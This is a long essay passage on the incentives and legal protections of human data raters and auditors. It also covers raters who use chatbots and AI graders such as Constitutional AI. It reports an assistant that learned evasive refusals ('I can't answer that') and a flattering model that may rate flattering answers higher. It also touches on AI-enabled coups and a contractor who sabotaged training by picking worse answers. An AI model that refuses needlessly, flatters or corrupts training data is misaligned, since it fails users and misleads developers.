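Under the old arrangement, auditors' reports were badly wrong. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while repeat readings found 59% above it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where repeat readings found only 19%. A false reading just below the limit keeps the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

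Under the new arrangement, false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but some auditors still misreported. For chimney particles, 39% of the auditors' readings fell in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. After adjusting for differences between firms, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central pool paid them. Bringing in more honest firms therefore can't explain the improvement, since many of the same firms reported truthfully at some factories and shaded their results at others, depending on the arrangement.

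About six months after the last audit, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this result, and capping the highest readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten.

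Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect by itself, since reported pollution at the plants with the new arrangement jumped when the bonus began at the turn of the year, but something else could have changed then too. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks their readings. And if nobody checks, an auditor on a generous fixed fee can still take payments on the side.

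### From factories to chatbots

An AI developer usually has more reason than a factory owner to want the truth. The owner needs a clean report to show the regulator, while a developer that trains on false ratings gets a worse model. In most everyday rating, low pay and haste are therefore bigger threats to accuracy than corruption. But when ratings decide whether a product can launch on time, or when the developer publishes them as proof that the product is safe, the developer has much the same reason as the factory owner to prefer a lenient rater. The vendor may always have that reason, because it needs the developer to accept each batch and renew the contract.

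Many of the things raters judge can't be checked the way a second instrument can check a chimney reading. In the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, 109 Mechanical Turk workers labelled tweets as hateful or not, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bonus for accuracy on a question like this would mainly reward raters for guessing the checker's opinion, which would bring back the problems of agreement scoring. Rechecking works better for questions with firmer answers, such as whether a dose is lethal or a quotation is invented.

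Gujarat also had a regulator that read the reports and could cut off a plant's electricity. Raters' reports ordinarily go to the vendor and the client. More honest ratings would give the client better information, but the client would face the kind of pressure that made the dirtiest factories clean up only if someone with power over it also saw the ratings.

The finding most likely to apply to raters is that the same people report differently when the terms change. A developer or regulator could therefore get more candid safety reports by changing the terms, without having to find unusually brave raters. It could have an independent body choose the vendor at random for the safety ratings before a launch, pay the vendor from a pool that all developers fund, and have specialists recheck a fifth of the work with plenty of time for each item. If 10,000 ratings take 15 minutes each at $15 an hour,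 the raters' wages come to $37,500. If specialists spend half an hour on each of 2,000 rechecks at $100 an hour, that adds $100,000. The checking would cost more than the rating, which may be why a vendor competing on price wouldn't offer it, but the total of $137,500 is tiny compared with the cost of developing a large model.

It is uncertain whether this would work as well for chatbots as it did for factory pollution. The developer would have to give the vendor an unreleased model, and a vendor hoping to win other contracts from that developer might still be lenient. Gujarat's auditors had less reason to be lenient because plants could no longer choose them. A version for AI might therefore have to bar vendors from rating the safety of their regular clients' models, which would be difficult when a few large developers use most of the big vendors.

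### How skipping can distort the data

Raters who can skip freely face fewer of these dilemmas because they don't have to choose between guessing and taking a penalty. But free skipping creates another problem, because people don't skip at random.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions, and it gives dangerous answers to 1% of the 900 easy ones and 20% of the 100 hard ones. That makes 29 dangerous answers, a failure rate of 2.9%. Now suppose the raters skip 60 of the hard questions. The remaining 940 contain about 17 dangerous answers, so even if the raters judge every other answer correctly, the measured failure rate is 1.8%, more than a third below the true rate.

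Raters seem to avoid work that takes too long. In the American survey, more than 60% said they skip or escalate tasks at least occasionally because the time allowed is too short, and a third said they do so frequently every week. Several of the Indian annotators preferred "easy tasks", meaning quick ones, because the daily target stayed the same even when a job required them to label every pixel. Long answers have more places where an error can go unnoticed, so a client loses a good deal if raters skip them.

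Raters' politics could also affect the data. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that right-leaning workers marked 41.5% of tweets as hateful when given a yes-or-no choice, while left-leaning workers marked 28.9%. (The left-leaning workers agreed more often with the researchers' own labels.) If the two groups were the same size, the average would be about 35%. If half of the left-leaning workers then skipped the job, it would rise to about 37%. That is a modest shift, and only very lopsided skipping would produce a large one. The study didn't measure skipping. Its closest evidence is the experienced worker with "a bit of power", who said he signs out of tasks that clash with his values.

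Skipping items out of distress may harm the data more, because the people who find abuse hardest to read may also be the best at recognising it. Denton and colleagues cite survey evidence that, among people who have experienced abuse online, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse.

This is a reasonable case against unlimited, unrecorded skipping, but it doesn't justify a ban. A rater who isn't allowed to skip will often guess, and the client can't tell a guess from a considered answer. The client can at least count skips if they are recorded.

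### Recording the reason and reassigning the task

A vendor can keep most of the benefits of skipping by logging the reason for each skip and sending the task to someone better placed to do it. A short list of reasons would be enough: too little time, not enough expertise, unclear instructions, distress, or an objection to the task itself. A task skipped for lack of time needs a longer time limit, and one skipped for lack of medical expertise should go to a doctor. If the reason was distress, the next person should be warned first and be free to decline.

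In the chatbot example, reassigning all 60 skipped questions would bring the measured failure rate back to 2.9%. The developer could instead reassign a random 20, which would spare people from reading the other 40. On average, four of the 20 would have dangerous answers, which implies about 12 among the 60. Adding those to the 17 already found gives 29 again. With such a small sample, the estimate could easily be off by several cases, but it would still be far better than ignoring the skipped questions.

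Raters will give honest reasons only if it is safe. At the Indian centres, a skip marked "objection" could have lowered the annotator's goodwill score, and most people would have learned to write "unclear instructions" instead. The vendor has to keep the reasons out of performance scores and pay for the time a rater spent before skipping. It could send the client only the totals for each reason, so that the client cannot identify a rater who objected. Some raters would abuse paid skips by skipping everything tedious and blaming the instructions. The vendor could catch most of them by checking a random sample of skipped tasks, much as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings.

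If raters skip 60 tasks and cite possible harm in 30 of them, a person with authority over the project should read those 30 before anyone reassigns them. If the next rater disagrees with an objection, the vendor should still keep it on file.

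## Legal and collective protection for raters who refuse or report

A law could forbid vendors from punishing raters who object, but a rater's protection depends on where she lives, whether she counts as an employee, and whether she refuses the work or reports it. Whistleblower laws generally protect only reporting.

Suppose a former laboratory technician, now freelancing on a vendor's platform, is rating chatbot answers about growing viruses for a client, under guidelines that favour the more complete procedure. After a few hundred pairs, she believes the project is teaching the model to help somebody make a biological weapon. Nobody has told her what the ratings are for, and she could be wrong. The client might be building a filter, as OpenAI was when Sama labelled violent texts for it, or measuring how dangerous the model already is.

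### What the contract allows

A freelancer can turn down a task without a special law. Scale AI told Silva, for the SOMO study, that contributors on its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work. But a platform that can end the arrangement at will can also stop offering a freelancer tasks without giving a reason. The freelancer would struggle to prove retaliation, because data workers often wait hours for tasks even when they haven't refused or reported anything.

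Non-disclosure agreements make it riskier for raters to report problems to outsiders. Before Amazon recommends a data vendor in its cloud marketplace, it checks whether the vendor's employees sign these agreements. Silva found no indication that it also checks their working conditions. A vendor that wants Amazon's recommendation therefore has more reason to keep its raters quiet than to treat them well.

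Such a clause may bind her less than she thinks. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people, including contractors, from trade secret liability if they confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to a government official or a lawyer. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or stop the vendor from closing her account.

Some contracts also limit what raters can do after a dispute. Silva cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation that found that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. Suppose a platform withholds $300 from each of 1,000 raters who objected to a project. If suing alone costs $20,000, it isn't worth it for any of them. If a joint case costs $100,000, each rater pays $100 and the case is worth bringing. A waiver rules out the joint case, so the platform could keep the whole $300,000.

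### The Outlier complaints

On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, where more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing workers to undergo biometric checks. It filed two of the complaints with Austria's data protection authority and one each with those of France, Italy and the Netherlands.

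*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports allegations that advertising and analytics trackers ran while people worked, that an outside firm called Persona repeatedly checked their faces and identity documents, and that Scale did not answer requests for their own data. The French complaint alleges that one tracker logged cursor movements and keyboard input, according to *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026). No regulator has ruled on these allegations. Scale called them "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent. It said it uses the tools to prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately.

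For a rater thinking of reporting a project, the more worrying document is Scale's own published notice from August 2026 about screen monitoring on some Outlier projects, described in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include other tabs and notifications. Scale deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Raters can refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on those projects.

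If a journalist's message appears on a rater's screen for six seconds, the chance that a screenshot captures it is about one in ten. After ten such messages, the chance that at least one has been captured is about 65%. The rater can avoid this by using her phone for the messages, but her evidence is on the monitored screen, and copying a task for a regulator looks much like stealing the client's data. A rater who isn't sure how Scale would treat the copy may decide not to make it.

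This is a guess about deterrence, because the complaints concern privacy and none of the three grievances is retaliation for a safety report. The unanswered data requests also matter, because if Outlier suspended her after a report, its records might be the only way to find out why. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her the right to ask for her data even as a freelancer.

In its defence, Scale publicly stresses consent, but Popular AI points out that Scale's monitoring notice relies on a different legal ground, the company's "legitimate interests". That ground doesn't require her agreement, but Scale must weigh its needs against her rights. A regulator could accept that protecting a client's secrets justifies some monitoring and still decide that taking a picture every minute is excessive.

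### Refusing work in the United States

American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. It excludes independent contractors, and Outlier classes its workers as contractors. The National Labor Relations Board can find that a supposed contractor is really an employee, but a rater would have to win that argument before anyone considered her objection.

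Even an employee has to connect the protest to the workers' own interests for it to be protected. A joint letter complaining that 15 minutes is too short to check an answer about viruses would very likely be protected, but one arguing only that the model shouldn't contain so much knowledge about viruses probably wouldn't be. Ed Stackhouse's letter to the Senate, which tied raters' short time limits to dangerous answers, is therefore a better example for raters to follow than a purely ethical protest.

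Legal protection also depends on the form of the refusal. Employees can generally strike by stopping work altogether, though an employer may hire permanent replacements if the strike is about pay or conditions. The law usually doesn't protect employees who stay at work, draw their pay and decline only the tasks they dislike. If a group of employed raters agreed to skip every virus question but do the rest, their employer could probably discipline them lawfully. This is unfortunate because a selective refusal would show the client much more clearly what is wrong.

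Federal safety rules allow an employee to refuse dangerous work if they reasonably believe there is a real danger of death or serious injury, have asked the employer to remove it where possible, and don't have time to get an inspector in. The rules concern danger to workers, and a rater who reads about viruses at a desk is in no physical danger, even if someone may later use the model to harm others. A moderator traumatised by violent videos has a better argument, but the rule was written for emergencies and is a poor fit for psychological harm that builds up over months.

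California law gives more protection to employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. That would help an employed rater asked to collect child abuse images, as in Sama's pilot for OpenAI. It wouldn't cover a rater who refused the virus questions, because comparing two answers about growing viruses is ordinarily legal.

### Whom California's AI law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes in detail whom the law protects.

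A "covered employee" may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. The definition excludes contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming. A freelance red-teamer may therefore have less protection than a salaried colleague who reads the results.

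Legislators had considered a broader rule. A California Legislature analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of the bill describes protections for "employees and contractors of large developers".

The rater could argue that she is an employee in practice. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business, which would be hard for a rating vendor to show. But she would then be the vendor's employee. The ban on retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks applies to a "frontier developer", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, and a rating vendor ordinarily isn't one.

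As the vendor's employee, she could still use California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that SB 53 preserves that right for employees it doesn't cover. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the client had committed in its framework to keeping detailed virology out of training, her task might be evidence of a violation. She would need to know who the client was and have read its framework.

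The bar for a catastrophic risk is high too. The risk must be that a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The virus project might qualify, but most of the harms raters see wouldn't. Grok's sexualised images harmed a great many people but didn't fit any category on the list. A chatbot that gave deadly cancer advice to 60 patients in separate conversations probably wouldn't qualify either, because deaths at different times may not count as a single incident, according to LawAI.

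SB 53 gives covered employees at large developers a decent internal channel for reporting. They can report anonymously, the company has to update them every month, and the board receives a summary every quarter. Shane Jones, who had an email address and no tracking number at Microsoft, would have had much less trouble with such a system. But a company may be able to guess who reported something if only a few people know about it, and the law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

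The penalties for retaliation are weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the whistleblower might cost the company more, but commentators disagree on how much. LawAI expects that a successful whistleblower could get damages, while Tech Policy Press criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages.

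The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help the freelance rater more. It would cover independent contractors and protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, with no threshold of 50 deaths. She could report to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company, and companies couldn't use contracts to take these rights away. It remains a bill, so she can't rely on it, and it would do little for a rater who refused a task without reporting anything.

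### Reporting in the European Union

If the same freelancer lived in Vienna, she could have much better protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. A vendor may not cancel a freelancer's contract because she made a protected report. If she shows that she reported and then lost the work, the vendor has to prove that it had another reason. This would help her considerably, since freelancers rarely have evidence of why the tasks stopped coming.

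However, AIWI, the whistleblower support group, says this protection depends on the contract being governed by EU law. Scale has no principal place of business in the EU, according to the complaints against Outlier, so a European freelancer should check which country's law her contract specifies. Some member states may also be slow to apply the directive to AI.

To be protected, she also has to report a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the breach would be a failure to do that. Training a model on virology isn't forbidden. A rater sees the questions and answers but not the developer's risk assessment. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach, not proof, but a few hundred virus questions may be rather weak grounds by themselves.

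The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, has an online tool for whistleblowers. The tool also takes reports about other activities that could endanger health or fundamental rights, so she may be able to use it to report a concern that falls short of a breach, though she would have weaker protection. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

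These deadlines are reasonable for an investigation but slow for a rating project. If the vendor delivers its data over six weeks and she reports on the first day, the feedback due at three months could come about seven weeks after the last batch. Her report is therefore unlikely to stop the training, but it could affect the release. The office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce since August, though WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

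The directive also protects her in limited circumstances if she goes to the press, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it doesn't give her a right to refuse the task. She could report the virus project with full protection and then lose her place on it for declining to continue, though the vendor would have to show that it removed her for the refusal and not the report.

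Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, might help her keep the account. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) counts it among the measures that made the EU a leader in workers' digital rights. The directive requires countries to presume that platform workers are employees if the facts show that the platform controls them. A human has to make any decision to close an account, and the platform has to give reasons in writing. The platform also has to let workers contact each other privately, which would make a joint refusal easier to organise.

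Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A rater can't fully rely on them against a private platform until her country has done so. Becoming an employee would make her harder to dismiss, but it would also give her less freedom to refuse work. A freelancer can decline a task because she has never promised to do it, while an employee who declines a lawful instruction may be in breach of her contract.

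### The liability question in Kenya

A rater in Nairobi cannot be sure which company she could hold responsible. The labour court's interim finding that Meta was the moderators' real employer would help her if it stands, but companies have been pressing Kenya's government to reduce their exposure to such claims. A business law bill that reached the Senate in late 2024 would make the outsourcing firm, not its foreign client, responsible for workers' employment claims.

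If raters can sue only the vendor, a client that sets a harmful task or an impossible deadline bears little of the cost and has less reason to listen to raters' objections. Supporters of this arrangement can argue that clear liability attracts investment and that the firm that hires people should answer for them. That would be fair if vendors could always pay, but Sama is now in liquidation. Silva cites Kenya in warning that companies can quickly move this work across borders, which pressures countries to weaken their protections.

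### What unions and associations have won

Workers can also bargain for protection that the law doesn't give them. The Alphabet Workers Union has the clearest results. It got six Appen raters reinstated and supported a campaign that raised pay on the Google project from $10 to $14.50 an hour. For someone who works 29 hours a week, that is almost $6,800 more a year, enough for some raters to risk losing a few tasks. But Silva reports that when Google left the following year, Appen cut at least 100 of its direct employees.

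In Dublin, workers at Covalen, a vendor whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition, higher wages and better leave and redundancy terms. Silva does not list a right to refuse harmful tasks among their main demands. This is understandable, since people who fear redundancy usually deal with that first. Organising is also difficult at many vendors. Of the four in Silva's sample that Fairwork has assessed, only one protects freedom of association.

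Kenya's Data Labelers Association addresses disclosure more directly. It wants an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, along with better pay and mental health care (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and then worked a second job pretending to be an AI companion in sexual chats. He has published an account of that work under his own name. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events in Nairobi to recruit members and help them tell their stories. So far it has mainly won attention, and there is no public sign that a vendor has agreed to loosen its secrecy terms.

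In April 2025, unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators in Nairobi. It has since called for limits on exposure to traumatic material and an end to unrealistic quotas. To stop a client from moving disputed work to another vendor, the alliance would need members at both vendors who were willing to refuse the work. It has no publicly known agreement to do this.

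### The right to refuse at Google DeepMind

Some of the best-placed workers in AI are still asking for a right to refuse. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in the UK wrote to management seeking recognition for two unions. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted Google to restore its old commitment not to develop AI for weapons or unlawful surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

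Talks about voluntary recognition failed. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that decides such disputes. The unions say management treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith. The committee still has to confirm that the unions have enough support for a ballot, which would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people.

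*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that management now argues it would have to bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which projects people work on. Management has a good legal case, because when the committee imposes recognition, British law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Anything more depends on the employer's agreement, so the staff could win the ballot and still not get the right to refuse.

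But they have other ways to put pressure on Google. Researchers are hard to replace, and DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over its military contracts, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She also made public a contract term that bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. By 1 December the company was considering changing that term in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. An Outlier freelancer who published her contract could expect to have much less influence, since the platform has about 900,000 others.

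An individual right to refuse wouldn't stop the military work, which may be why the staff also intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. The ballot covers only DeepMind staff, so raters at Google's vendors would get no right to refuse unless Google wrote one into its contracts with those vendors.

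## Raters who use AI and AI that replaces raters

Raters gain little from a right to refuse if the client can do without them, and AI already does part of their work. Some companies use models to rate other models' answers, and some raters quietly give their tasks to a chatbot.

### Contractors who used AI to train AI

In mid-September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. Their work includes training the chatbot to flatter people less and not to present itself as human. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that vendors had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for having AI do this kind of work. The story draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, the projects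 can include more than 10,000 people.

Nobody has published the number of dismissals. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, and that using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the vendor that two of the contractors worked for, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the story excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

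Other contractors do much of the checking for AI use. Their instructions forbid them to use detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or any AI. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI text and work that comes back very quickly. They must not tell the people they suspect which signs they noticed, because that would help people hide their AI use.

Such clues can lead reviewers to suspect innocent people. Suppose 10% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers spot 80% of those but also wrongly suspect 5% of the rest. They would suspect 800 people correctly and 450 wrongly, so more than a third of the suspects would not have used AI. Mercor may well filter out such mistakes before it removes anyone, but it doesn't explain how in its statement. A rater who never learns what the evidence was can hardly dispute it. A vendor could also easily use the charge as a pretext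 for removing a rater who complains too much, though no one has alleged that a vendor has done so.

Low pay probably explains some of the cheating, but perhaps not all. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) cites reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments. The contractor with the termination letter said they had felt no joy in the work and "just needed a little boost".

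### Why a copied rating contains no objection

The vendors are right to care about raters using AI, both because it can produce bad data and because raters who share a chatbot also share its mistakes. Suppose five raters each have a 30% chance of noticing a subtle danger in an answer. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 83%. If all five instead ask the same chatbot, which detects the danger 60% of the time and gives everyone the same verdict, each rating is twice as likely to be right, but the chance that anyone reports the danger falls to 60%. In the other 40% of cases, all five ratings miss the danger, and the client mistakes them for five independent opinions.

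If only three of the five raters copy from the chatbot, the majority answer is still always the chatbot's. Agreement scoring marks down the two who did their own reading whenever they disagree with that answer. The chatbot may also be a version of the model that the raters are supposed to correct. Flattery is one of the faults the Project Lily contractors are there to catch, and a model that has learned to flatter people may well rate flattering answers higher.

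A rater who pastes a task into a chatbot may not have read the answer she is rating. If she hasn't, she can't be disturbed by it, wonder what the project is for or tell a journalist about it, even though the client has her name on the rating.

If a rater reads the answer, decides it is dangerous and uses AI only to tidy up her explanation, the objection is still hers. The rules for OpenAI's reviewers ban even that, including Grammarly and AI translation. A blanket ban is easier to enforce, but it hinders raters who can recognise a danger yet struggle to describe it in English.

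Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who has trained models for several companies and sometimes deliberately picks the worst answer to sabotage the training. This is a kind of objection, but the client can't tell it from carelessness. It also has very little effect. If 300 people rate the same pair and 70% would normally choose the better answer, one rater who always picks the worse answer lowers that to about 69.8%. The contractor suspected this, because hundreds of other people were rating the same sort of material. If the sabotage did work, it would harm the chatbot's users.

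### Grading against written principles

AI companies also produce AI ratings on purpose. The company then knows which ratings came from a model, and it chooses the model and writes the instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any harmful answers.

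The researchers first had a model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful output, criticise its own answers according to a written principle, and rewrite them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers, then had it produce two answers to each prompt. They gave a second model, the grader, a multiple-choice question asking which answer better satisfied a principle from a set of 16, and used the probabilities it gave to the two choices as the label. They mixed these labels with human ratings of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it to train the assistant, as in ordinary RLHF.

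Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. Crowdworkers had also written many of the provocative prompts and supplied the helpfulness ratings, but none of them helped decide which answers counted as harmful during training.

Replacing raters with AI gives the developer more control. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", and the assistant had learned to give them. Anthropic considered this a fault and used the new method to train an assistant that explains why it won't help. That was probably an improvement, but it also let the developer leave out the raters' preference for caution. Bai and colleagues say one of their motives was to let a developer change its objective without collecting new human labels. When GlobalLogic relaxed its rule on repeated slurs, it had to tell its raters, and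 some of them told the Guardian. A developer with an AI grader can make the same change by editing a sentence in the grader's instructions, and only a few people need to know.

On the other hand, anyone can read 16 principles if the developer publishes them, while nobody can make sense of tens of thousands of separate human labels. Outsiders could object to a published principle before it shapes a model, though they would still have to trust that the developer uses the principles it publishes.

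A single grader can also push a whole model in the same wrong direction. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it began answering most hostile prompts by telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for." This fault is harmless and easy to spot, but they worried about faults that are not, and warned that developers who need less human feedback might release models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

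### How much rating AI does now

Anthropic still has Claude grade answers. Its 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, lists rankings of possible responses among the training data that Claude produces for future versions. Google's search team already gets far more ratings from models than from people. The "critic" feedback in Gemini 3 Pro's safety training presumably comes from models too.

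AI companies still rely on people. OpenAI still has thousands of contractors, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. The companies don't publish what share of the ratings behind a model comes from people, and a raw count would be misleading anyway, because a few hundred expert ratings could matter more than a million automatic ones.

Some of GlobalLogic's raters may have been helping to build AI that would replace them. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* reports that Wired reviewed internal documents suggesting the company was developing AI that could automate rating. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) adds that workers feared they were "being set up to replace themselves". GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters that summer, but neither account shows that the AI worked or that it had taken over their jobs.

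A rater who objects to training such a system can stop supplying labels but can't take back the ones she has already delivered. Those labels may also hide disagreement. If GlobalLogic trained the system on ratings that colleagues had argued over until they agreed, the data would include the agreed answer but not the objection that somebody dropped. The system would then repeat that answer on every similar task, with no colleague there to disagree.

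### Power that needs fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue more generally in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power illegally have always needed many others to go along with them, and that AI that can do their helpers' jobs would remove that need. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) makes the same point about soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. If enough of them refuse, a plainly illegitimate plan becomes very hard to carry out.

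Raters have never had the power to stop anything by refusing, as soldiers can stop a coup. Meta replaced about 200 moderators in Nairobi within roughly ten weeks, and no government could replace its army that quickly. Automating raters' work therefore takes little power from them to block anything.

Replacing raters with AI could take away far more of their power to inform the public. TIME learned about Sama's work for OpenAI from internal documents and four of the labellers. If a model had done the labelling, reporters would have had no labellers to interview. If a client replaces 490 of 500 raters with software, even just to save money, the chance that anyone discloses anything could fall from about 92% to 5%.

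The government in Zittrain's example would have had to hire a crowd again for each new protester. But once crowdworkers have helped train face recognition software, as some on Toloka may have done, the police can search for the next protester without them. Refusal is then useful only while the system is being built, when workers are least likely to know what it is for.

### Whether an AI grader could refuse

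One answer to this worry is to train AI to refuse. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, interprets this as actively encouraging conscientious objection. A more ambitious proposal, from a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Davidson, is for AI systems to follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, so that no single leader controls them all.

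An AI grader that refused a task could block it much more effectively than a human rater could. If 5% of people decline a task, someone else usually does it. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if one copy declines, sending the task to another won't help. The client would have to change the instructions, retrain the model or find a different one. But if the model doesn't recognise the harm, its copies will all miss it, and the client won't get even the few skips that a human workforce would have produced.

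There is little evidence that an AI grader would refuse. Bai and colleagues showed that a model can learn to turn down harmful requests from users and explain why, but that doesn't show it would refuse to grade data for its own developer. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants from Claude, not how Claude behaved in a test, and Anthropic can rewrite it. A grader that sees two answers about viruses knows as little about the project as the freelance rater would. Anthropic concedes that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a catastrophe without breaking any of its absolute rules. Those rules forbid only certain actions by Claude and don't direct it to prevent harm by others, so a grader could obey them without alerting anyone.

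Developers could test this fairly easily by hiding a few batches from an obviously illegitimate project in a grader's ordinary work, then counting how often the grader refuses and checking whether a person ever hears about the refusals.

### Less trauma, and perhaps more leverage

A better argument for automation is that it spares people from horrible material. Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may no longer need "an army of human red teamers" for this work. They offer no data on this, but the Sama labellers' accounts of how the reading affected them are reason enough to take the argument seriously. It would be perverse to keep people reading about child abuse mainly because one of them might someday go to the press.

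How much automation helps raters depends on the work it leaves them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are vile, and a model handles all the harmless items and 30 of the vile ones. People then read 20 vile items instead of 50, which is 60% less exposure in total, but those who do this work read nothing else all day. They would need shorter shifts and better pay than someone who sees such items occasionally. Workers who lose their jobs to automation also need another income, as Sama's labellers told their managers when the OpenAI work ended.

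The remaining raters may be specialists, which could give them more bargaining power. xAI said it wanted many more specialist tutors when it dismissed about 500 others. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for some expert trainers, and people who earn that much can more easily afford to lose a task. Specialists are also more likely to recognise a subtle harm. A virologist, for example, can see a danger in a laboratory procedure that most people would miss.

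But well-paid raters may still lack leverage. Bianet describes even the elite trainers as expendable. It says many are laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who can't find other work, so a vendor may have plenty of qualified applicants. According to Goreja, GlobalLogic hired as many as 2,000 "super raters", many with advanced degrees, but their expertise didn't protect them from layoffs or get the agency temps equal pay. There is no documented case of expert raters using their scarcity to stop or change a harmful project.

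Experts on a small team would also have to be much more likely to go public than ordinary raters are. If each of 500 ordinary raters has a 0.5% chance of going public, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. For a team of ten experts to match that, each would need about a 22% chance. Someone earning $150 an hour under a strict secrecy agreement has a lot to lose by going public.
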